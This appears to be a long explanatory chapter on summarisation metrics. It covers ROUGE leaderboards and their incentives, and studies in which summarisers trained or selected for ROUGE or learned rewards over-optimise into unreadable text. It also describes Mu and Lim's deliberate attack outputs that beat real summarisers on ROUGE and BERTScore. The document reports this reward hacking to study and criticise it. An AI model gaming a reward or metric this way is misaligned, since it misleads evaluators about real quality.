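Project A is more tuning, which raises the score by 0.5 points, about as much as summarisation papers typically report. For 56-word summaries, that is one more word shared with the reference in every three or four summaries, which no reader notices. Project B cuts the share of summaries with an error from 20% to 10%, but lowers the score by 0.3 points because the corrected wording matches the references slightly less often. Which project is better depends on how the team's reward is calculated.

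| Reward rule | Before | After A | After B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place by ROUGE-1 | 2nd | 1st (44.7) | 4th (43.9) | A |
| ROUGE-1, minus 0.05 for each percentage point of summaries with errors | 43.2 | 43.7 | 43.4 | A |
| ROUGE-1, minus 0.10 for each percentage point of summaries with errors | 42.2 | 42.7 | 42.9 | B |
| How often readers prefer the summary to the old version | 50% | 50% | 55% | B |

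In the last row, readers always prefer a corrected summary and choose at random when they see no difference. Project B corrects 10% of the summaries, so it wins all of those comparisons and half of the rest. In the two middle rows, the formula includes factual errors, but Project B wins only if the penalty, which someone has to choose, is more than 0.08 ROUGE points per percentage point of errors.

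If the deadline moved and the team could do both projects, its system's score would rise to 44.4 and its errors would fall by half, but the system would still rank second, 0.01 points behind MatchSum.

### A rank and a user's interests

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe this mismatch in economic terms, where "utility" means the benefit a consumer gets from a good. They treat the leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compare it with a practitioner who uses the model. If a leaderboard represented practitioners well, the two would have the same utility function. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky find three differences between the two functions.

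A practitioner gains a little from any increase in accuracy, but a leaderboard rewards an increase only when it moves a model past another. Suppose a simple model has 78% accuracy, a small neural network 81%, and a large, state-of-the-art model 92%. Many users might be happiest with a light model at 85%, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it because it would not take first place.

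Leaderboards also usually ignore size, speed and energy use, so the top-ranked model can be useless to someone who can't afford to run it. A model that handles unusual inputs better, or is equally fair to different groups of people, doesn't rank higher unless the test set measures these qualities. In summarisation, the same problem applies to factual consistency, because ROUGE doesn't compare summaries with their source texts.

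One objection is that people build practical models anyway. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves mention DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that is 40% smaller and 60% faster but keeps 97% of its language ability. They reply that the incentive for such work comes from outside the leaderboard, and that more people would do it if it also raised their rank. That is plausible, but their paper is an opinion piece and they did not measure anyone's utility. The step function also describes only readers who look at rank alone. Readers who check the scores can see that fourth place is half a point behind first and choose the system that is cheaper to run.

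### Competition for first place

Developers also react to one another, and two papers from 2026 model this with game theory. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study developers who can spend resources on "benchmaxxing", meaning work that specifically raises a benchmark score. In their game, a benchmark designer first chooses how to evaluate models, and then the developers compete. Nobody directly observes a model's true quality, and its developer can push the visible score above what that quality would earn. Their main question is whether the ranking still puts the better models first.

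Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, consider how much developers invest and in which abilities. Their simplest case has two developers and one ability. If they invest $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first developer's payoff is its chance of winning a comparison minus its costs:

$$u_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(x_1-x_2)}} - \alpha x_1$$

Here α is the cost of a unit of investment, and τ is how sharply the evaluation separates the two. When τ is small, a slight lead raises the chance of winning only a little, but when τ is very large, even the slightest lead wins almost every time.

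Raman and colleagues prove that whenever τ is greater than 4α, no pair of investments exists that both developers would want to keep. Suppose τ = 10 and α = 1. If the developers invest equally, a little extra investment returns τ/4, or 2.5, per unit and costs only 1, so each has a reason to invest more. If the second developer invests nothing, the first's best investment is about 0.21, which leaves the second with a payoff of 0.11. The second could then raise its payoff to 0.47 by investing twice as much as the first, so it has a reason to overtake the first.

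Developers compete less frantically if small leads matter less or each further improvement takes more effort. The competition can then reach a stable outcome, which depends on the developers' strengths. Those with similar strengths tend to build similar systems, while those with different strengths may specialise. The evaluator also affects the outcome by choosing a weight for each ability. In this model, work on an ability with zero weight is wasted effort unless it also improves something that counts. A ROUGE ranking gives factual consistency close to zero weight, so the team in the example would choose Project A.

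Raman and colleagues also examined ratings of 422 models on LM Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, but some differences persisted, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing. Raman and colleagues say the data don't establish that evaluation caused these patterns. A developer might fix a weakness because customers complained, and the ratings would look the same.

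### What researchers report

Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational-linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other automatic metric. In their broader audit of 66 text-generation papers, 73% reported a human evaluation, but only 30% gave a reason for their choice of metric and 38% for their choice of dataset. About half made claims about overall quality that their evaluations did not test.

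In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) examined the reasons researchers give for choosing metrics. They reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, about 100 of which evaluated a generation system. Automatic metrics appeared in 98 papers and human evaluation in 59. Of 634 uses of a metric, 77% had no explanation, and another 10% were explained only by the metric's use in earlier work. Researchers justified a metric by its correlation with human judgments in only five cases.

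Summarisation researchers usually report ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, a habit that Gehrmann and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Alexander Rush and colleagues. That paper used a subset of the scores from DUC 2004. The choice was not based on an experiment, and DUC had moved to a different set by 2005. Later authors who wanted comparable numbers had to report the same three scores, whatever they thought of them.

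The largest recent count of evaluation methods is in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026). They used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers and analysed 3,334 on text generation, published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of these used automatic metrics throughout the period. The share using language models as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their model judge against people. In summarisation, the dominant metrics were still ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words. Yang and colleagues find that researchers add newer metrics without dropping the old ones, which they call "metric inertia".

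A separate survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), found that the share of papers on generating long texts rose from around 30% to 50% in 2025, but the share with human evaluation stayed at around 20%.

Dataset use is also concentrated. CNN/DailyMail was the second most used dataset among the text-generation papers that Yang and colleagues processed, appearing in 303 of them, and XSum was fourth, with 230. But 84% of the papers in Gehrmann and colleagues' audit used several datasets, so a paper that uses a popular one may use others as well.

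### Did leaderboards cause these habits?

Counts of published papers can't show why researchers made these choices. The best evidence on motives comes from Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, who interviewed 18 people working on text generation and surveyed 61. Of those surveyed, 77% overall and 90% of academics said that one purpose of their evaluation was to report results in a paper. Respondents called correctness important more often than any other quality, also at 77%, yet 85% often or always used automatic metrics, including word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE that measure correctness poorly. Half of them considered automatic metrics a reliable way to assess systems.

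The survey also shows how scores can filter research before publication. Among those who hired online workers to judge texts, 47% said that they often or always did so only for systems that had scored well on automatic metrics. One interviewee explained that there are too many candidates to show people all of them. A version that readers would have preferred can therefore be discarded before people judge it, as can also happen at WMT, where AutoRank scores determine which translations people will judge. Zhou and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent the field, and they asked about metrics and evaluation in general, not about leaderboards.

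The timing suggests that ranking websites did not start the habit of using ROUGE. Reiter recalls that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 International Natural Language Generation conference (INLG) included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, eight years before Papers with Code launched, researchers expected summarisation papers to use ROUGE. It needed few resources and was ready to use, and datasets with a single reference summary made it the obvious choice. Leaderboards may have strengthened a habit that would have persisted without them.

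Community norms also seem to matter. According to Reiter, human evaluation had become unusual at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences by 2010, but the smaller INLG community still insisted on it. Both groups had the same metrics available, but they worked on different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reviewers' expectations.

After adjusting for year, conference and the use of model judges, Yang and colleagues also found that summarisation papers were 15% more likely than other papers to include human evaluation. Translation papers were about half as likely, even though WMT has kept its human judges. These figures are evidence against the simple explanation that a prominent ROUGE leaderboard drives out human evaluation. Researchers also change the metrics they use. The share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025,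 while the share using COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, rose to 39%.

A stronger test would compare similar research areas before and after one of them gained or lost a leaderboard. Any changes after Papers with Code closed in July 2025 would be hard to attribute to the closure, because model judges were spreading at the same time and could have changed evaluation anyway.

The best-supported claim is that researchers write evaluations largely for reviewers and colleagues, rely on familiar scores, and rarely explain why. It is reasonable to infer from the incentives that leaderboards strengthen these habits, but the size of the effect is unknown.

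### The case for leaderboards

Without a shared test, each team can choose its own documents, systems to compare against and measure of success. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has described how this damaged speech recognition and machine translation. In the 1960s, critics complained that researchers in both fields made grand claims without measurable progress, and US funding fell. When DARPA resumed funding in the 1980s, it did so with a shared task, shared data and an agreed score. Later contests, including DUC, followed this model.

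The statistician David Donoho, drawing on Liberman, calls this arrangement the common task framework in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). It has three parts: public training data, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scores their entries on data they haven't seen. Donoho considers it a main reason for the success of machine learning. Competitors get quick, objective feedback, and their small improvements add up because everyone can see which methods worked.

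A leaderboard makes it harder for researchers to rely on hand-picked examples, because it scores every system on the same test set. A few well-chosen samples could have made See and colleagues' pointer-generator look better than any simple method, but it scored below Lead-3 on the common test set. A leaderboard can expose a weak system even when its metric is crude, provided someone includes the right baseline.

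A public test is also open to people without a reputation or an invitation. A student can download CNN/DailyMail, run a new system and compare it with Google's. Large companies still have an advantage, because they can afford larger models and the cost of computing doesn't affect rank. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call the leaderboard approach "remarkably successful" at producing more accurate models, but suggest that publishing computing costs would let smaller groups compete on efficiency.

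A leaderboard's ranking can remain meaningful after years of competition on the same test set, at least in image recognition. In the best-known check, in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. However, ImageNet scores count correct labels, which is close to what a user wants from an image classifier. ROUGE could rank systems just as consistently on new articles and still measure the wrong quality.

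Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are necessary but that their organisers need to question them and try other methods of evaluation. Their example is WMT, whose organisers spent years collecting human ratings of translations by a method that later proved unreliable for high-quality systems. The method sometimes ranked human translations below machine output. But researchers trained better metrics on those flawed ratings, and some of these metrics agreed more closely with experts' later judgments than with the ratings they were trained on.

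## What happens when a system is trained to raise its ROUGE score?

ROUGE is a formula, so a program can compute it during training and adjust a summarisation system to raise it, much as Och's minimum error rate training did with BLEU in translation. Several groups trained systems this way between 2017 and 2022. Some also had people read the output, which shows how the summaries changed as the score rose.

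### From imitation to reward

Neural summarisers normally learn by imitation. Given an article $x$ and the opening words of its reference summary $y^*$, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that the human writer used. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is:

$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x)$$

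Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, describe two drawbacks of training a network to predict each next word of a reference summary. During training the network always continues human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own, so one early mistake can lead to others. The loss also treats the reference as the only right answer, although many other wordings would be just as good.

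ROUGE can't simply take the place of this loss. Training makes tiny changes to the network's internal weights, and a tiny change usually leaves the words of the summary, and therefore its ROUGE score, exactly as they were. Reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty by rewarding whole summaries. In the version that Paulus and colleagues used, called self-critical training, the network writes two summaries of each article. It produces $\hat y$ by taking the most probable word at every step, and $y^s$ by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If $r$ is the reward, here ROUGE-L, the loss is:

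$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

Suppose $\hat y$ has a ROUGE-L of 0.36 and the random summary has 0.40. The bracket is then −0.04, so making the random summary more probable lowers the loss. If the random summary had scored 0.30, the bracket would be positive and training would make that summary less probable. The formula reflects grammar and consistency with the article's facts only through their effect on ROUGE.

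Paulus and colleagues expected that a system could exploit this, so they also tried a mixed loss that keeps some imitation:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma)L_{ml}$$

They set γ to 0.9984, but imitation has more influence than this suggests because the two losses are on different scales. With a reward difference of 0.04, as in the example, the reward term multiplies each word's log-probability by about 0.04 and the imitation term multiplies it by 0.0016, a ratio of 25 to 1. The imitation term also always pushes towards human-written text, while the reward term changes sign from one sample to the next.

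### The highest score and the least readable summaries

Paulus and colleagues trained one network by imitation, then trained it further, once with the reward alone and once with the mixed loss. They tested all three models on the version of CNN/DailyMail that hides names. For 100 randomly chosen test articles, five online workers also rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

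| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three models, the one trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but the raters gave it the lowest marks for both qualities and liked the mixed model best. A leaderboard sorted by ROUGE-1 would have ranked the raters' least favourite model first. In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues report the reward-only model's score of 41.16 alongside the mixed model's favourable human evaluation, as if one model had earned both.

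One of their examples is an article about the racing driver Jenson Button. The reward-only summary starts well and then breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. The most common fault in the reward-only summaries was short, cut-off sentences towards the end. When the team tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

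The arithmetic of F1 may explain the fragments. Suppose a summary has an F1 of $F$, and the system adds one more word that has a probability $q$ of adding a match. Using the formula for ROUGE-L, the expected score rises if:

$$\frac{2(L+q)}{|s|+|r|+1} > \frac{2L}{|s|+|r|} \quad\text{or, more simply,}\quad q > \frac{F}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L of 39, including any word with a better than 19.5% chance of adding a match raises the expected score. A stray "in" or "race" could meet that condition even if it ruins the sentence.

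Neither rating scale specifically covered factual errors, so the raters' preference for the mixed model doesn't show that it was accurate. Its summary of the same article falsely calls Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found an even larger gap. They started from a small version of Bottom-Up, the system that had passed Lead-3 in 2018, and continued training it with different rewards. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles on the same two scales.

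| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| With a ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| With a reward based on questions | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The system's ROUGE-1 score of 45.62 is higher than those NLP-progress lists for BART, PEGASUS or MatchSum, yet readers gave its summaries 2.14 out of 10 for readability. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. The ROUGE-2 score was a warning sign, because it was below even Lead-3's 17.70: the system matched more single words than Lead-3 but fewer two-word phrases.

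The question-based reward measures whether a question-answering program, reading only the summary, can fill in names deleted from sentences in the article. Scialom and colleagues combined two such measures with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to human ratings. When they weighted the three parts equally, ROUGE-L counted for relatively more and readability dropped to 5.94. ROUGE could therefore be used as part of a reward, provided the other parts outweighed it.

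### ROUGE-trained systems that people preferred

Other researchers trained with ROUGE and got summaries that people liked at least as much as those of earlier systems. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) split the job between two networks, an extractor that picks sentences from the article and an abstractor that rewrites each one. They trained the abstractor by imitation, then left it unchanged while they trained the extractor with ROUGE. They rewarded the extractor when a rewritten sentence matched its counterpart in the reference, and gave no reward for surplus sentences. ROUGE could therefore influence what the summary covered and when it stopped, but not how the abstractor wrote.

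Three people compared each of 100 summaries from Chen and Bansal's system with those of See and colleagues' pointer-generator. Chen and Bansal's system won by 137 votes to 120 for relevance and by 133 to 128 for readability, with the rest tied. If the voters had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 137 to 120 would still occur about 30% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the ROUGE reward didn't harm readability than that it improved the summaries.

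The system in Pasunuru and Bansal's (2018) *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* beat the same pointer-generator more clearly, by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. Chance alone would produce such a split about 3% of the time. Pasunuru and Bansal used a mixed loss and alternated between two rewards. One was a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words. The other came from a classifier that estimates whether each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference. They multiplied the classifier's score by the summary's relative length because very short sentences got misleadingly high scores.

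In both studies, people compared the new system with the pointer-generator rather than with the same system before ROUGE training. Part of their preference may come from other design choices, such as Chen and Bansal's use of separate models to select and rewrite sentences. The table compares the changes in ROUGE-1 after training with a reward.

| System | What the reward could change | Imitation kept? | Change in ROUGE-1 | Readability |
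|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, reward only | every word | no | +2.9 | 6.76 to 4.18 |
| Paulus and colleagues, mixed | every word | yes | +1.6 | 6.76 to 7.04 |
| Scialom and colleagues, ROUGE-L reward | every word | yes | +3.4 | 7.07 to 2.14 |
| Chen and Bansal | choice of sentences | yes, for the writing | +1.7, and 0.8 more from a final reranking step | preferred 133 to 128 |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | every word, with a second reward | yes | +1.0 | preferred 54 to 33 |

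Summaries stayed readable when a frozen abstractor or a sufficiently strong imitation term, rather than ROUGE, determined how the sentences read. Keeping some imitation was not enough by itself, since Scialom and colleagues did so and their model still became hard to read. The two models that became hard to read also gained the most ROUGE-1 from the reward. Five results from different networks and raters can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a modest gain from this kind of training is safer than a large one.

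### Rewarding one summary at a time

Lin had tested ROUGE on each system's average score over many documents. Reinforcement learning compares individual summaries of a single article, so errors in the scores don't average out. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested ROUGE on individual summaries, using existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the human ratings and ROUGE scores was 0.290 for ROUGE-1, 0.259 for ROUGE-2 and 0.274 for ROUGE-L. Raters considered only 39% of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE-1 to be good.

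They then trained a small network to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.505 with ratings not used in training. To test this learned reward directly, they retrained Chen and Bansal's extractor with it and left the abstractor unchanged. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but the average human rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The system with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75% of the documents, and the original on 15%. The number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two. The sample was only 20 documents with three raters, although the difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

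Chen and Bansal's system had compared well with the pointer-generator, so this experiment shows that a ROUGE reward can produce worse summaries than another reward would, even when it does no visible damage. In another comparison, five people rated three extractive systems on 30 articles. The ratings fell as ROUGE-1 rose: the system with 39.6 got 2.52 out of 3, the one with 40.0 got 2.27, and the one with 41.5 got 1.66. The lowest-rated system produced the longest summaries and repeated itself, which Böhm and colleagues think explains both its high ROUGE and its low rating. However, the three systems differed in more than their rewards.

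### Ranking candidates by expected ROUGE

Later developers mostly raised ROUGE by choosing among summaries that a model had already written. A network can produce many summaries of one article, and normally outputs the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In *SummaReranker*, Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022) measured the effect of this choice for PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail. The model's usual output had a ROUGE-1 of 44.23. When they generated 60 candidates per article and used the reference to pick the highest-scoring one, ROUGE-1 was 57.70, a gain of more than 13 points without any change to the model. By comparison, the best abstractive score on NLP-progress rose by about 8 points in five years.

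A real system doesn't have the reference summary, so it has to estimate which candidate would score best. In SimCLS (2021), BART generates 16 candidates and a second network, trained to rank candidates by ROUGE, selects one. SimCLS reached a ROUGE-1 of 46.67. SummaReranker has a similar second network, which takes the article and each candidate as input and estimates the probability that the candidate has the best score. Ravaut and colleagues trained this network on several metrics at once, and with ROUGE as the target, SummaReranker reached 47.16.

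Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, put the ranking inside the summariser itself. They noticed that BART is a poor judge of its own candidates. Given the best and worst of them by ROUGE, it assigned the higher probability to the better one only 54.8% of the time. To train BRIO, they generate candidates for each training article, sort them by ROUGE so that $S_1$ is the best, and add this loss:

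$$L_{ctr} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\; f(S_j)-f(S_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

Here $f(S)$ is the length-adjusted log-probability that the model gives to a candidate, and λ sets a margin that grows with the distance between two candidates' ranks. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the model already prefers the better candidate by at least that margin. Otherwise, training raises the better candidate's probability relative to the other's. The total loss is the imitation loss plus γ times $L_{ctr}$.

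| γ | 0 (BART) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.29 | 46.01 | 47.22 | 47.78 | 46.83 |

The ranking loss produced BRIO's leaderboard score of 47.78. Giving it too much weight lowered even ROUGE, because the model needs the imitation loss to remain able to generate text. After training, BRIO ordered the best and worst candidates correctly 79.6% of the time.

Ranking candidate summaries probably harms readability less than rewarding each sampled summary, because the candidates come from a model that already writes fluently. But it doesn't protect against false statements in the same way. If a candidate with an invented detail shares more words with the reference than an accurate one, BRIO's training ranks the inaccurate candidate higher. *BRIDO* (2025) criticises BRIO for this and proposes ranking candidates partly by how similar they are to one another, which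 should penalise details that appear in only one candidate.

### Over-optimisation curves

How far can a developer push a score before the summaries get worse? Researchers at OpenAI measured this in Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They worked with posts from the website Reddit, whose authors often add a short summary marked "TL;DR". Hired labellers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better one. From about 65,000 such comparisons, the team trained a reward model, a network that predicts which summary a labeller would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make a summariser score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the original, imitation-trained summariser:

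$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi^{RL}$ and $\pi^{SFT}$ are the probabilities that the new and original summarisers assign to the summary. The penalty has much the same purpose as the imitation term in a mixed loss. A larger β keeps the summariser closer to its starting point.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. This larger version had slightly lower ROUGE scores on the Reddit posts than the imitation-trained models, so a ROUGE leaderboard would have ranked it below them despite the improvement.

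Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N selection to compare ROUGE with the reward models as optimisation targets. The 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model wrote N summaries of a post, a metric scored them, and the team kept the highest-scoring one. This requires no training, and raising N optimises the selected summary more strongly for the metric. They went up to N = 2,048 and asked labellers to compare the selected summaries with the human-written ones.

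As N, the number of candidate summaries, increased, labellers' preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than their preference for those selected by the reward models. It also fell faster after its peak. This is an example of over-optimisation, since ROUGE kept rising while quality declined. ROUGE kept rising because adding candidates cannot lower the highest score.

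A weak correlation between ROUGE and quality would not by itself make quality decline. Suppose both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.27, close to what Böhm and colleagues found. Picking the highest-scoring of 8 summaries would then raise quality by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, and picking from 2,048 would raise it by about 0.9. Quality would keep rising with the number of summaries, but more and more slowly. A decline therefore means that the relationship changes among the highest-scoring summaries, which may score well because of features that add matching words but make them worse to read.

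Stiennon and colleagues found a related change when they checked how often various judges agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries by the same model was better.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeller | Larger reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
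| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

On the strongest model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with labellers no more often than chance. Agreement fell partly because the comparisons were harder, since labellers also agreed less with one another. But the labellers and the reward model still did better than chance, as did choosing the longer summary, which matched labellers' preferences 55.8% of the time. ROUGE had become uninformative for the summaries that a developer at the top of a leaderboard would need to tell apart.

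Learned rewards fail in the same way if a summariser is optimised against them too heavily. In a separate experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the original summariser. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's actual preferences. Their extreme example had a divergence of 250, compared with 14 for their final 6.7-billion-parameter model. It ended many of its summaries with "pls halp" and summarised a 28-year-old's wish to learn gymnastics as "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???"

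The final reward models also had weaknesses. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the new version higher only about 65% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. The model also sometimes scored a post's title repeated twice higher than the title alone. In these experiments, a learned reward allowed more optimisation than ROUGE before quality fell, but it did not prevent the fall, and it required thousands of hours of labelling.

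### Rewards since 2025

Researchers still train summarisers on automatic scores, now often with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of summaries, and each one's reward counts relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO resembles self-critical training, except that it compares each summary's score with the average for a group of sampled summaries instead of the score of the model's most probable summary. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward that combines an F1 score for matching topics with a score for length. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) applies GRPO to long answers, with a learned scorer called PrefBERT as the reward. Both methods penalise moving away from the original model.

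These rewards address ROUGE's dependence on exact wording, but GRPO can magnify small errors in any reward. Because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, summaries that differ by half a point produce as strong a training signal as summaries that differ by twenty. If the metric can't reliably distinguish between similar summaries, much of the signal from those small differences is noise.

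## Can a system score high on ROUGE without writing good summaries?

Paulus and colleagues' reward-only model produced fragments as a side effect of training. Other researchers have deliberately looked for text that scores well but that nobody would accept as a summary. A score can also be too high because the programs that compute ROUGE differ and many contain errors.

### Broken sentences that outscore real summaries

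Mu and Lim set out to build a system that would score higher than a good summariser while producing plainly worse output. They chose a kind of output so bad that it needed no human evaluation.

Their system works in two steps. First, a neural network reads the article and predicts, for each word, whether the reference summary contains it twice, once or not at all. This is easier than writing a summary, and it can find most of the words in the reference summaries, because about three quarters of those words also occur in the articles. The network is a standard language model, RoBERTa, with one extra layer, and training took less than 14 hours on a single graphics processor.

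The program then uses a simple rule to put the predicted words in order. It finds the longest unbroken run of them in the article, copies it to the output, crosses those words off its list, and repeats until the longest remaining run has fewer than three words. Copying whole runs keeps some of the word pairs that ROUGE-2 counts and some of the word order that ROUGE-L measures, but no step makes the output grammatical.

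In one test article, the former cricketer Andrew Flintoff worries that Kevin Pietersen may never play for England again. The system's summary begins almost normally, saying Pietersen is "running out of time to resurrect his England career Flintoff". It later reads "Former England star Andrew. batsman has been . since being sacked 14 months ago after", and it ends with "the Ashes and he s". The table compares this output with the summary from SimCLS, the 2021 system that chooses among BART's candidates. The reference summary has 50 words.

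| Output | Words | Words that match the reference | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS | 51 | 28 | 55.45 | 18.18 | 41.58 |
| Broken sentences | 45 | 27 | 56.84 | 21.51 | 44.21 |

The SimCLS summary matches one more word of the reference than the broken text does, but the broken text has a higher ROUGE-1 because it is six words shorter. The last 13 words of the SimCLS summary are about Flintoff's hopes for a cricket tournament, which the reference leaves out. Those words lower its precision, but a reader would much rather have an unneeded sentence than a summary that stops in the middle of a word.

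The result holds for the whole test set. The next table includes METEOR, a word-matching metric that gives credit for synonyms. Mu and Lim tested two versions of the attack, one that stops at runs of three words and one that also accepts runs of two. Both include a string of symbols, which affects only BERTScore.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
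| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Attack, runs of three or more | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Attack, runs of two or more | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

Accepting shorter runs includes more of the predicted words, which raises ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but it breaks up more word pairs. Of the three ROUGE scores, the attack falls below BART only on ROUGE-2. Its ROUGE-2 score is still about two points higher than that of Lead-3, whose sentences are at least readable.

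### The full stop that beats every summariser

BERTScore is meant to avoid ROUGE's dependence on exact wording. A language model, originally BERT, turns each token of the summary and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The metric then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If $s_i$ and $r_j$ are the vectors of the summary and the reference, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, then:

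$$P = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(s_i, r_j) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(s_i, r_j)$$

BERTScore is usually the F1 of these two values. "Shut" can therefore earn nearly as much credit as "closed".

Mu and Lim found that a "summary" consisting of a single full stop has an average BERTScore of about 89.2 with the default settings, higher than any summariser they compared. For the Pietersen article, the full stop scored 88.47 and SimCLS's summary 85.56. The formula probably explains part of this, because the precision of a one-token text is that token's best match, and nearly every reference contains a full stop. Raw BERTScores are also close together, with only 2.4 points separating the pointer-generator and SimCLS, so a small distortion can change the order.

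A full stop scores 0 on ROUGE, because ROUGE counts only words. To raise all the scores at once, Mu and Lim put a long string of symbols in front of the broken sentences. They found the string with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. ROUGE ignores the symbols. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so a long enough string keeps the broken sentences out of the BERTScore calculation. When Mu and Lim averaged each system's rank on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, the attack came second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART, so adding METEOR and BERTScore to a ROUGE leaderboard would not have exposed it.

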